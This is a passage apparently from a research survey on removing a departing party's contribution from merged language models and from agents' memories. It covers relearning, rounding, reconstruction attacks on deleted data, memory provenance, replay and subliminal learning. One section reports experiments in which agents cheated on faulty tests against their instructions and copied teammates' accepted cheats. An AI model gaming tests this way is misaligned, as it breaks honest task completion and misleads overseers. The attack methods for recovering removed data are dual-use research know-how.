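The training settings also affect the result. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that with one common optimiser no model, including the retrained one, relearned anything, while another optimiser ruined all of them. Some edited models seemed robust when the fine-tuning data contained only retained examples, but most of the forgotten content returned once the data included removed examples too. A model's failure to relearn is therefore evidence of removal only if the same test can detect residue in other models. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) fine-tunes every model on 50 removed documents with identical settings and draws conclusions only about how the models rank.

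A merged model can relearn removed knowledge without an attacker. The remaining parties may well continue to fine-tune it, and Xiao and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on harmless, unrelated tasks brought such knowledge back.

### Recovery after rounding

Operators often round a finished model's weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. Rounding can erase a party's contribution, as in the merged adapters described earlier, but it can also erase the edit that removed the contribution. If an edit lowers a weight from 0.52 to 0.47 and the available 4-bit values are 0.25 apart, both numbers round to 0.5 and the edit is lost. *QUAIL* (2026) explains the return of forgotten knowledge this way. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) notes that the gaps are about 16 times smaller at 8 bits. The two weights in the example would then round to about 0.516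 and 0.469, preserving most of the change.

This explanation is incomplete, because small edits to many weights can survive even coarse rounding. Suppose the available values are 0.25 apart and the weights are spread evenly between them. An edit of 0.05 then moves one weight in five to the next value, so the average change is still 0.05. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (2026) argues that edits normally survive for this reason and traces the failures to the software that researchers used for removal. Two widely used programs store the weights in BF16 during removal by default. Most updates are then too small to register, and 83% to 95% of the weights that should change do not. The changes that do register are mostly in weights near zero, which some 4-bit formats round to the same value. If this is right, at least some of the reported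 fragility is avoidable.

*DurableUn* (2026) compared seven removal methods under simulated 4-bit rounding. The method that worked best at full precision was also the most easily undone by rounding. Accuracy on the retained data hardly changed, so a general change in the model's performance does not explain why the forgotten answers returned.

Rounding changes every model somewhat, so the reference model needs to be rounded too. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) does this for news articles and books, with two measures of memorisation for each. Rounding changed the retrained reference model's four scores by −5.9 to +2.8 points, and those of a model edited with the paper's method by −5.4 to +9.4. The largest increase restored some of what the edit had suppressed. It raised the edited model's score to 28.8, still below the 35.4 of the rounded reference model, which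 had never seen the articles.

### Behaviour that persists

Removal can also fail in ways that show in ordinary use. *ShadowBench* (2026) asks indirect questions about particular people to test models that should have forgotten them. For famous people, the models often reconstructed the forbidden name in their written reasoning, with a leakage rate above 74%. For little-known people, they never produced the name but still correctly answered 60% to 90% of questions about the person's attributes. Testing a model that had never learned about these people would show how many of those answers can be guessed.

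Asking a question only once can miss much of the information that remains. In the news experiment, the model edited with NPO reproduced almost no text word for word. But when Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question, their leakage score was 90.9, compared with 96.4 before removal. This test also needs a control, because a model with no information about a party may still produce its correct year by chance in 64 attempts.

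When a client leaves federated learning, further training by the remaining clients may not remove its influence on the shared model. The survey *Federated Unlearning* describes a simulation with 500 clients, 4% of whom took part in each round. One client left after 50 of the 100 rounds. In every later round that the researchers tracked, the shared model still predicted that client's training data better than a model retrained without the client.

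The traces left after removal may come mostly from a small part of a party's data, since any model can predict the more ordinary examples, even without having trained on them. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) therefore divides the removed examples by how strongly the model had memorised them. For the most strongly memorised group, the edited model's accuracy differed from the retrained model's by 7.5 percentage points with 10 clients, 3.2 with 20 and 8.0 with 50.

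Some tests are poor at detecting what a model knows. Chen, He and colleagues trained models with and without target knowledge and checked how well 13 measures distinguished the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A statistical comparison with the retrained model's answers scored 0.991, but accuracy on classification questions scored only 0.604. An operator who relied on classification questions could easily miss knowledge that remained after removal.

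### Damage to the parties who stay

Removing A may make the merged model worse for B even if the removal is perfect, because B may have benefited from A's skills. The retrained reference loses those benefits too, so the removal itself is responsible only for any loss beyond the reference's. The operator has to measure this extra loss separately for each party.

*Federated Unlearning in the Wild* (2025) shows that removal can have uneven effects. In an image recognition task, the accuracy that removal was meant to reduce fell by only 10% to 17% after retraining. Approximate methods reduced it much further, in one case from 94.3% to 7.9%, but severely harmed results for other classes and clients. One client that had not asked for removal lost 26% of its accuracy on the affected class. In another task, some clients' results improved.

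Removal can do the most harm to the parties whose data most resemble the departing party's. *FedShard* (2025) points out that an attacker could exploit this by joining with data similar to a rival's and then requesting removal. Severe harm could also lead other parties to leave, and each departure would require another removal.

Repeated removals can add to the damage. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) removed news articles from a language model in four successive rounds. Their method, which repairs performance on retained data before each small forgetting step, remained stable, while the strongest competing method collapsed.

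Removal can leave a model's performance largely intact. *FedCARE* (2026) reports an accuracy of 78.5% after removing a client, compared with 78.6% for retraining. In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed nearly all the target knowledge from language models, which lost 3.1% of their general performance on one benchmark and 1.7% on another.

Damage to a model can also make removal look more thorough than it was, because a model that can hardly answer anything will also reveal little about A. In Chen, He and colleagues' comparison of ten methods, gradient ascent scored highest for resisting attempts to recover the removed knowledge, but it scored 0.066 for general usefulness, compared with 0.444 for a model trained only on the retained data.

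The remaining parties may lose privacy as well as accuracy. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) tested a membership inference attack on an image classifier before and after the classifier was retrained from scratch without some of its training data. On CIFAR-10, the attack correctly identified 80.3% of the retained images as training data before removal and 90.9% afterwards. On three other datasets, the rate rose by between 6.6 and 11.1 percentage points. These figures don't include false positives, so part of the increase could come from the attack labelling more images of every kind as training data.

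### Comparing the model before and after removal

Removing a contribution can expose it to anyone who has both versions of the model. If the merge is a plain sum of task vectors, removing A's vector is exact, so subtracting the new version from the old one gives exactly A's vector. Comparing the versions from before and after A joined reveals it too. Anyone who also has the base model can add the vector to it and recover A's complete model, which A may never have published.

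When the operator removes training data instead of a task vector, comparing the models before and after removal is less direct but can still reveal a lot about the deleted data. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) began the formal study of such attacks. One case it covers is a classifier that gives each input the label of the most similar training example. Deleting an example changes the classifier's answers only for inputs near that example, so someone who can query both versions can reconstruct it completely. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) achieved nearly perfect reconstructions from linear regression models. In *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024), differences between the two models' weights revealed features of the deleted data, and differences between their outputs revealed its labels.

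Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, showed that this also works for language models, even when the developer retrains without the removed data. They assume someone has kept the old model, or its word probabilities, and knows the beginning of a removed text. A word that has become much less likely after retraining is probably part of that text. For example, suppose the old model gives "influenza" a probability of 35% and "asthma" 30% as the next word in a patient's record, while the new model gives 40% and 5%. Someone with only the old model would guess influenza, but the drop in probability suggests asthma.

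Some removed texts may be recoverable from the old model alone, so it is the right control. The table gives the percentage of removed texts that Wu, Pang and colleagues completed exactly from their first half.

| Dataset and model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and books, Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
| News and books, Llama 2 7B | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
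| Invented authors, Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| Invented authors, Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |

Having both models increased the share of the texts that could be recovered in every case, though by less when the old model had memorised them more thoroughly. Without the removal, someone with the old model could have recovered only the share in the middle column.

Comparing a model's versions from before and after removal can reveal which data was kept as well as which was removed. Fu and colleagues trained a classifier on the differences between the two versions' predictions to sort images into removed, retained and never used. When the data had been removed with SISA, an exact method, the classifier was right 95.6% of the time on TinyImageNet. All three defences they tested, including adding noise during training, made the attack less successful but also lowered the model's accuracy.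 Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, offered the best compromise.

The leak also creates a problem for a party that wants proof of removal. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) explains that a difference large enough to prove that the operator deleted a text is also large enough to reveal which text it was. Even the new model alone can reveal the text if it refuses to answer certain questions or assigns unusually low probability to certain texts. The paper proposes making the difference large inside the model, where an auditor can check it, and hiding it from ordinary users.

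### What the departing party keeps

The departing party may also keep what it gained from the others. A client that leaves federated learning already has a copy of the shared model, which contains the other clients' contributions.

In the one-weight example of federated training, the joint model's weight was 1.875 after two rounds, while A alone would have reached 3. If A leaves with the joint model, the difference of 1.125 is residue from B. Further training on A's data would halve that difference at every step. The simulation with 500 clients, which covers the opposite case, suggests that a neural network may retain much more.

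In a merger of finished models, A's own model contains nothing from B. But if the merged model is a plain sum of the two parties' vectors and A has a copy of it, A can subtract its own vector to get an exact copy of B's model, even if the operator has lost A's vector.

The same tests apply with the roles reversed, and the control is the model A would have trained alone. However, B and the operator can't run tests that need A's weights unless A cooperates. Changing the merged model also doesn't force A to delete its copy.

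### Whether exact removal leaves residue

Exact removal leaves no residue in the new model's weights, because its result is by definition the retrained reference. Probing, relearning or rounding those weights can reveal nothing about A that the same test on the reference would not.

But the attacks by Wu, Pang and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues succeeded after exact removal, because they also used the model's old version. Exact removal changes one set of weights, but it does not delete copies that other people have downloaded, answers they have saved, or models they have trained on the merged model or its outputs. Suppose someone has trained a student model to imitate the merged two-weight model, which computes 4x. After A leaves, the operator's model computes 2x, as B's does, but the student still computes 4x.

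A defender of the definition could reply that these are failures to control distribution, not removal. That is reasonable if A only wants the operator's current model to be free of its contribution. If A is leaving because its data must not remain in use anywhere, the reference has to cover everything made from the merged model, and the operator needs a provenance record, a log of which models and stored outputs came from which contributions. Each derived model needs its own removal, and a student model trained on the merged model's answers contains no separate task vector from A to subtract. This reply is strongest when the operator has never released the merged model, saved its outputs or trained anything else on it, because almost nothing is left to trace once the operator replaces and deletes the old weights.

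## Withdrawing from cooperation by messages

If a principal's agent only exchanges messages with other agents, the principal can stop the agent at any time. However, the other agents may already have stored, summarised and acted on the messages they received, and their operators may also have trained them on those messages.

### What builds up in an agent's memory

A language model with fixed weights carries nothing over from one call to the next. It responds to its context, the text that the surrounding software gives it each time, and anything the agent appears to remember comes from what that software has saved. Besides the transcript of messages, this can include:

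- summaries and extracted facts, which the model has written itself
- embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text so that the software can search for it
- plans, unfinished tasks and procedures for later use
- a key–value (KV) cache, which holds intermediate results from reading the context so that the model need not read it all again

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) adds permissions, credentials, commitments and effects in the outside world, such as a partly completed purchase. Its survey of 435 works found that researchers have studied how agents accumulate and retrieve such information more than how agents can give it up.

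In most of the experiments below, a user asks an assistant to forget something. A message from another principal's agent enters the context in the same way, but the recipient's principal controls the stored copies. The departing party can only ask for deletion. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that an outside party's acknowledgement of such a request does not verify that the party has deleted anything.

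### Following one message

Suppose A's agent works for a manufacturer and tells B's agent, which works for a retailer, that the factory will close for the first half of March. B's agent summarises the day's messages and notes that A cannot deliver in early March. The next morning it reads this summary and plans to order 500 extra units by 15 February.

If A leaves and B deletes the message, the summary still describes the closure in different words. If B deletes the summary too, the plan remains. A search for A or the factory would miss the plan because it mentions neither, but B's agent would not have made it without A's message. Deleting the plan does not cancel the order once the agent has placed it.

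Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, gives similar examples from current chatbots. In one conversation, a user says they live in Paris, and the model acknowledges it. Even with both messages deleted, a reader can still infer the city from two later replies. Limiting the model to the five most recent messages does not help, because an early message can influence a later reply that is still among those five. In Copilot, a fact the user had removed from the saved memories came up again because it was still in the chat history.

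Ohrimenko therefore proposes deleting a message together with every reply that the model generated with that message in its context, every reply generated with one of those replies in its context, and so on. A provenance record of which messages were in the context for each reply makes these descendants easy to find. But if the software always includes the previous exchange in the context, deleting one message requires deleting everything that came after it. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, gives the model at most five earlier messages, chosen for their similarity to the current question, so that fewer replies depend on any one message.

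### What a model can recover after deletion

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an agent reveals a secret after the original record has been deleted. It uses 200 profiles, each with an invented secret, and runs each profile twice. In one run, the agent received the secret, and the software summarised the agent's memory and then deleted the original record. In the other, a neutral message replaced the secret and everything else stayed the same. This control shows how often the model would have guessed the secret.

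When asked one direct question, Qwen2.5-7B gave the exact secret in 68% of the profiles, and in 64% of a second set of 200 profiles with unfamiliar names and wording. It never gave the secret in the control runs. The summaries joined the records word for word, so they contained the secret by design, and the experiment measured how readily the model would reveal it.

In a second experiment, the software kept no complete copy of any secret. It stored the three parts of each one (a region, a code word and a number) in separate records, along with the rule for combining them. Qwen, Mistral and Phi-3 models still reconstructed the exact secret in 62% to 99% of cases. When the number was missing, they never produced the whole secret, but they gave the correct region in 69 to 104 of 104 cases, which a test for only the complete secret would miss.

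Saleh and colleagues reduced recovery to zero by deleting or rebuilding every summary that the provenance record linked to the deleted source. They had made this record complete, which operators of real systems may find difficult. A filter that stopped the agent from storing the secret again had no effect on the first disclosure.

The scoring could also miss leaks. In one test, Mistral and Phi-3 officially scored zero because their answers were not in the format the scoring program required. Mistral's raw replies contained the secret in 77 of 104 cases, and Phi-3's did in 78.

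### How many memories depend on one message

A conversation turn can have many descendants in a system where the model writes its own memories. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model process 2,795 turns of long conversations. For each session, the model read the new turns and three related earlier memories, then wrote a summary and up to eight facts, producing 967 derived memories in total. On average, each turn had 58.2 of these memories as descendants, and each memory had 167 turns as ancestors.

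Before the run, Ameur and colleagues added 35 secrets, such as door codes, to the conversations. Afterwards, they deleted the turns that contained the secrets and searched the system as an attacker who had every file and all current encryption keys. They repeated the test with a larger writer and 71 secrets. The table counts a secret as recovered even if the attacker found only its topic.

| Method of deletion | 1.5-billion-parameter writer, of 35 | 7-billion-parameter writer, of 71 |
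|---|---|---|
| Delete the original records | 35 | 70 |
| Destroy the key that encrypts each original record | 22 | 67 |
| Linera, tracking only the three most similar items in the context | 3 | 13 |
| Linera, tracking everything in the context | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary deletion left copies in unused parts of the database file. Destroying the original records' encryption keys made those copies unreadable, but not the summaries and facts that the model had derived from the records. Linera, Ameur and colleagues' method computes each memory's key from the keys of everything the model read when writing it. Destroying one message's key therefore makes every memory derived from it, directly or indirectly, unreadable, including copies in backups, without the operator having to find them.

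This protection also removes memories that owe nothing to the deleted message. A memory with f ancestors survives the random deletion of a share p of all turns with a probability of about

(1 − p)ᶠ

If the operator deletes 1% of the turns, a memory with four ancestors has about a 0.96 chance of surviving, while one with 167 has about a 0.19 chance. In the 1.5-billion-parameter run, that deletion erased 74.8% of the derived memories. When the model extracted facts from four turns at a time without reading earlier memories, the loss was 3.9% on the two conversations tested. An operator who expects withdrawals could therefore keep different parties' messages in separate summaries.

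The agent can also write new memories from the remaining turns. With the larger model writing the memories, a score for answering questions from memory fell from 27.8 to 13.8 after 1% of the turns were deleted. It returned to 27.9 after the model spent 19 minutes rewriting the affected summaries and facts.

Ameur and colleagues also tested mem0, a widely used memory program, which turned six messages into 11 memories. They searched for the sensitive topics and deleted every match. This removed three memories, and none of the remaining active memories mentioned a secret. But all three secrets were still on the disk, because mem0 keeps a history of deleted memories.

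Other memory systems have the same problem. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted, corrected or otherwise invalidated stored items in six systems, including mem0. The agent could still access 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items, depending on the system and the kind of change. Their method first withdraws everything derived from the invalid item, then rebuilds what the remaining records can support.

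After deletions, it rebuilt 22.4% of the items eligible for repair in a set of tool-use tasks and 5.1% in a set of long-term memory tasks. Trying to repair everything raised these figures only to 24.6% and 5.5%. Many of the items, such as stored final answers, needed the deleted record as an input, whereas the summaries in Ameur and colleagues' experiment could draw on many other turns.

### Replaying the session without the message

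Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, define exact removal for an agent's working state. The reference is the state the agent would have reached if the message had never arrived. Let Rₜ be the agent's complete state after step t, including its summaries, plans and KV cache. Let oₜ be what the agent receives at that step, and θ the model's weights. Then

Rₜ = F(Rₜ₋₁, oₜ; θ)

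where F stands for everything the model and its software do in one step. If the message arrives at step τ, the actual session and the reference session are identical up to step τ − 1. The operator can therefore restore the state from just before the message and run the later steps again without it:

1. Use the provenance record to find the step at which the message first entered the context.
2. Restore the last state before that step, by cutting off the later part of the KV cache.
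3. Remove the message from the input, and keep all other inputs.
4. Run each remaining step again, so that the agent writes new summaries and plans.

For a session of T steps, this takes T − τ + 1 steps. Yao and colleagues prove that no exact method can guarantee fewer if it can only read stored states and run the agent forward. In a session of 100 steps, removing a message that arrived at step 81 takes 20 steps, and removing one that arrived at step 11 takes 90.

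They tested this on 280 sessions from three benchmarks. In each session, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model received a target item, used it in an answer and often in a summary or plan, then continued with other turns. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which the target leaked in response to a later task, and the average number of tokens (short pieces of text) the model had to reprocess.

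| Method | LongMemEval | ToolSandbox | AgentDojo | Tokens processed again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86 | 100 | 97 | 36 |
| Delete the stored record | 86 | 100 | 97 | 36 |
| Tell the agent to forget | 38 | 72 | 0 | 55 |
| Delete the source but keep what the agent derived from it | 84 | 94 | 39 | 200 |
| Delete the source and everything derived from it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Replay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 133 |
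| Restart the whole session without the target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,235 |

Deleting the stored record had no effect because the target was still in the running session. Telling the agent to forget also left the target there, but made the agent reveal it less often. The zero for AgentDojo is especially weak evidence of forgetting, because the later task there never asked for the target. When Yao and colleagues used six prompts, including one that asked what the agent had been told to forget, at least one of them revealed the target in every session tested.

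Deleting everything derived from the source stopped the leaks, but it also removed summaries and plans that the agent would have had in some form anyway. Its later actions therefore differed from those in the reference session, but they matched after replay.

Replay processed about one-ninth as many tokens as a full restart. A restart that reused the cached tokens before the target processed only 202, so much of the saving came from ordinary caching. The rest depended on knowing which later turns were unrelated to the target, and the experiment supplied that information.

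Deleting only the target's own entries from the KV cache still let the target leak in 13% to 93% of sessions, depending on the benchmark, because the model had computed later entries while the target was in its context.

The information can also affect decisions without appearing in any output. In another test, a user revoked a preference against one of two similar providers. An agent that had never received the preference avoided that provider 32% of the time. An agent that had received it still avoided the provider every time after the operator deleted the stored preference, and 80% of the time when the operator removed the source but kept the agent's own notes. None of these agents mentioned the preference, so searching their answers would not have revealed its effect. Replay brought the rate back to 32%.

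### When replay is exact

Replay produces the reference state only if several conditions hold.

Replay must use the same model weights as the original session. If B's operator has since installed a newer model, replay shows what that model would have done instead of what the original model would have done. If the operator has trained the model on A's messages, A's influence is also in the weights θ, and replaying with those weights does not remove it.

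The log must contain every input, and the provenance record must show when the model read each item. Recording everything in the prompt is safer than guessing what influenced the model. For example, Linera's less strict version had three leaks. But even a full record of prompts misses memories that a tool reads on its own.

Generation must be reproducible, but a model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the operator has to save the random seeds or have the model always pick the most likely word. In all 450 of Yao and colleagues' tests, replay with matching seeds reproduced the reference answers token for token. However, Ameur and colleagues found that a few of a model's answers changed when it ran on a different processor. Without exact reproduction, the operator can only aim for the same probabilities of future behaviour.

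The withdrawn messages must have had no lasting outside effects, because replay cannot undo such effects. Yao and colleagues run tools that can have such effects in a simulated environment during replay, which only stops the agent from sending a second email or placing a second order. In the example, B's agent would no longer plan to order 500 extra units, but B would still have to cancel the actual order.

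Cooperation adds another difficulty because the other parties' messages may have depended on A's. Suppose B's agent asked a third company, C, for the extra units, and C replied with a price. The method keeps C's reply as a fixed input, even though C would not have sent it if A had not mentioned the closure. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limit for cases where human replies would have been different. If C is also an agent, the operators could replay both agents together, but C's principal would have to agree and keep a log too. As in joint training, exactly removing one party then requires repeating some of the others' work.

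### Backflow between weights and memory

An agent can hold the same information in its weights and in its stored memory, so information removed from one may return from the other. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this backflow. A model that has learned a fact may state it in a conversation, and the software then saves it as a new memory. The software may also retrieve a stored fact and put it in the context of a conversation, and developers may later train the model on that conversation.

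The method deletes the information from the memory before training the weights to forget it, because retrieved text could otherwise bring the information into the training. The second step makes the model's answers to the targeted questions resemble those of a randomly initialised network, while ordinary training on other data preserves its general ability.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter medical model, using 100 exam questions as the data to forget. The table gives accuracy in percent and the success of a membership inference attack, where 0.5 is chance level.

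| Where they removed the questions | Targeted questions | Unseen questions | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 89.3 | 91.0 | 0.637 |
| Memory only | 85.7 | 88.3 | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3 | 91.0 | 0.583 |
| Memory and weights | 73.0 | 92.5 | 0.552 |

Removing the questions from both places worked best by these measures, though changing the weights alone had almost the same effect on accuracy. The resulting model probably differs considerably from one that never saw the questions. After removal from both places, it answered 92.5% of unseen questions correctly, so a model that never saw the 100 targeted questions would probably have answered far more than 73% of them correctly. The training seems to have suppressed the answers more than removal required.

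An agent may also look the information up again. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats tools such as web search as a third route by which deleted information can return. In the paper's experiments, the stored memories never contained the forgotten facts, so the results cannot show how often an agent would recover them from memory.

Backflow matters for cooperating agents as soon as one party trains its model on the transcripts. If B has done this, deleting A's messages from B's memory doesn't remove what B's model learned from them. To check that A's contribution is gone, B's operator would need to run the tests used for weights, such as relearning, and also search the stored texts.

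### Traits passed on through innocuous messages

Training on another model's messages can transmit traits that the messages never mention. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In their experiments, a teacher model was told to love a certain animal and then continued sequences of random numbers. A filter removed any output containing anything other than numbers. A student model trained on the remaining sequences sometimes named the same animal as its favourite, although it had never seen the teacher's instructions. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in an open Qwen model.

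Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, examined how the student acquires the trait. They trained Qwen students on 10,000 number sequences using low-rank adapters of different ranks. The effect was usually strongest at a medium rank, which differed between animals, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. They suggest that at some ranks the adapter can match the teacher's numbers only by also learning the preference.

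The trait also depended strongly on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. Before training, the model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. One student was trained with the default prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen. In tests, it named wolves 50.4% of the time with that prompt and 12.9% without a prompt. Another student, trained with a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT, named wolves 97.9% of the time with that prompt and 0.9% with the Qwen prompt.

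The trace is in the student's weights, but particular words in the context activate it. When Nief and colleagues switched the adapter off only while the model processed the word "Qwen", most of the effect disappeared.

If A's agent had been the teacher, deleting its messages after training would leave B's model unchanged. Reading the messages would not help B's operator, because they contain only numbers. If the adapter is still separate, the operator can delete it and train a new one without A's messages, but this also removes everything else the adapter has learned. A test for the trait could easily miss it unless the test used the same prompt as the training.

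Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1. Their explanation may not apply to OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

### Habits that stay in the conversation

An agent can also pick up a habit from messages without training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents whose weights stayed fixed. The agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade.

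In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of their members' work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. The effect varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid then gave agents a new problem with an empty team record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. Clearing the record did not remove the effect of seeing the cheat, because the first problem was still in the agent's conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, which could easily differ from 32% by chance. Starting a new conversation therefore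 removed most or all of the effect.

Correcting the record worked less well. When told in a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, compared with 96% without the note. A principal that leaves because its agent behaved badly should therefore not rely on a retraction, because it leaves the bad example, and possibly the method for copying it, in the other agents' context.

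The habit did not carry over in every setting. In networks of 256 agents, where the record marked no work as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

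## Is merging weights inherently harder to reverse than exchanging messages?

A departed party's influence can persist both in a merged model and in the memory of an agent that only read its messages. There is still a plausible argument that a merger is harder to undo. It has four premises:

1. To remove one party's contribution, somebody must know who contributed what.
2. Messages arrive one at a time, so a reader can tell who sent each one, whereas a sum of weights does not show its parts.
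3. After an exchange of messages, every party's model still exists, whereas a merged model can replace the originals.
4. Repeating a conversation takes less computing than repeating training.

### Whether removal requires knowing who contributed what

An operator can sometimes remove A's contribution without knowing what it was. If nobody else has contributed since A joined, the operator can restore an earlier copy of the weights or of an agent's memory. If B and C have joined since then, the operator also needs their contributions, but still not A's.

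Knowing who contributed what may also not be enough to remove A's contribution. After joint training, subtracting A's logged updates can give the wrong model, because other parties' later updates may have depended on them. A conversation has the same problem if C replied to something A wrote. Removing A's contribution therefore requires either knowing its exact effect on the result or having everything needed to rebuild the result without A.

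### Attributing messages and weights

The sum of weights alone is not enough to recover the individual contributions, but an operator who has stored A's task vector can subtract it exactly. The attribution then comes from the operator's records.

Attributing messages to their senders also depends on records. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) joined the outputs of four to six agents into one text, without names or logs, and asked language models which agent had written each part. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 assigned 19% to 32% of the tokens correctly. Random guessing would give about 25% for four agents and 17% for six. A statistical method that compared passages with a profile of each agent assigned 73% to 77% correctly.

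Without names, it is also harder to tell which agent caused a failure. In a second set of transcripts, a language model that read the whole transcript identified the responsible agent in 54% of cases, but in 4% after Nian and colleagues removed the agents' names.

Their solution is to mark the text as agents write it. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words, and an auditor who has all the keys can detect the pattern. This method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens correctly in the first test and raised the success rate in the second from 4% to 24%. It works only if the agents cooperate when they write, and heavy rewriting weakens the marks. If B's agent summarises A's messages in its own words, the summary has B's mark.

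When nobody has kept records, messages still have one advantage over merged weights. Each word in a transcript comes from one agent, so the auditor only has to label each word with the right agent. When weights are summed, each one can mix contributions from all the parties, so labelling the weights would not separate them. But messages lose this advantage once an agent summarizes what others sent, since a single sentence can draw on several senders.

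### Whether the separate models survive

Merging two models leaves both originals intact unless somebody discards them. That is usually avoidable, since a 7-billion-parameter model takes up only about 14 GB in a 16-bit format, and an adapter far less. With joint training, however, the model that B would have trained alone may never have existed.

When agents A and B exchange messages, A keeps its own model and has nothing to recover. But if B's operator trains B's model on A's messages, the earlier version survives only if the operator saved a copy. Subliminal learning makes that copy more important, because the messages may not show what the model learned from them. B's operator therefore needs to save a copy beforehand, as a party to a merger does.

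### The cost of starting again

As a rule of thumb, a language model needs about two arithmetic operations per weight to read one token and about six to train on it. The table applies this to a model with 8 billion weights, a replay of 133 tokens (the average in Yao and colleagues' tests) and a training run of 50 billion tokens.

| Way of removing a contribution | Approximate number of operations |
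|---|---|
| Subtract one stored task vector | 8 × 10⁹ |
| Replay 133 tokens of conversation | 2 × 10¹² |
| Train again on 50 billion tokens | 2 × 10²¹ |

Replaying a conversation takes far less computation than repeating joint training, but subtracting a stored vector takes even less. The gap between replay and training narrows when agents have worked together for a long time, though replaying a billion tokens would still take only about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 150 times fewer than the training run.

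Some effects cannot be undone with any amount of computing, such as an order that B's agent has already placed. This is a serious objection to the idea that conversations are easy to reverse. But a merged model can also place orders, advise customers and write software before A leaves, so the objection applies to both arrangements if they have been used for the same purposes and length of time.

### Three meanings of "inherently"

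If "inherently harder" means impossible in principle, the claim is false, because an operator with the right records can subtract A's vector from a plain sum, or redo another merging rule or the joint training without A. Without records, messages can be just as hard to trace. In the earlier example, B's agent planned to order 500 extra units because A's factory would be closed, but a forecast of higher demand could have led to the same plan. Nobody can tell from the plan alone which messages produced it, just as nobody can recover the two task vectors from their sum (4, 1) alone.

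If "harder" means that reversal takes more computing, the answer depends on how much later work built on A's contribution. Removing an early input from either a conversation or joint training means repeating the later steps it affected. Joint training usually has far more later steps, and A's influence on the shared weights can affect all of them. In a conversation, a provenance record may show that some later turns never had A's message in their context, so the operator can skip them. Reversing joint training therefore usually takes much more computing than reversing a conversation, while reversing a sum of finished models takes less.

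The claim could also mean that merging, as usually practiced, is harder to reverse. A merged model typically has one owner, who can merge the remaining parts again, but independent parties would have to agree on who keeps the vectors, the coefficients and the base model. Zhao and colleagues found that agents' memory systems do not guarantee a clean withdrawal either.

### A comparison under matched conditions

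A fair comparison between merging weights and exchanging messages has to match both the records kept and any later learning. Comparing a merger without records to a conversation with complete logs makes merging look harder to reverse than it is. Later learning occurs when the parties continue to train the merged model, or when a recipient's operator trains its model on the messages.

| Conditions | Merged weights | Messages |
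|---|---|---|
| Records kept, no later learning | Subtract A's vector or merge the others again. The result is exact. | Replay without A's messages. The result is exact, except where other parties' replies depended on A. |
| Records kept, later learning | Return to the version before A joined and repeat the training without A. | Replay without A's messages, and retrain the recipient's model from a version that had not learned from them. |
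| No records, no later learning | Estimate A's vector from its data, or return to the base model and lose every party's contribution. | Erase the recipient's whole memory, which also deletes what it learned from everyone else. |
| No records, later learning | Use approximate unlearning, or start again from the base model. | Erase the memory and use approximate unlearning on the weights, or start again from an earlier public model. |

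How hard a contribution is to reverse depends more on whether the operators kept records and whether a model learned afterwards than on whether the parties merged weights or exchanged messages. The two arrangements differ most in the third row. B still has the model it trained after erasing its agent's memory, but returning a merged model to its base also removes B's own training, unless B kept a copy. Messaging is therefore safer for parties that have not planned for a withdrawal, because it preserves each party's model automatically, but parties that plan ahead can remove the difference.

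### FlexOlmo

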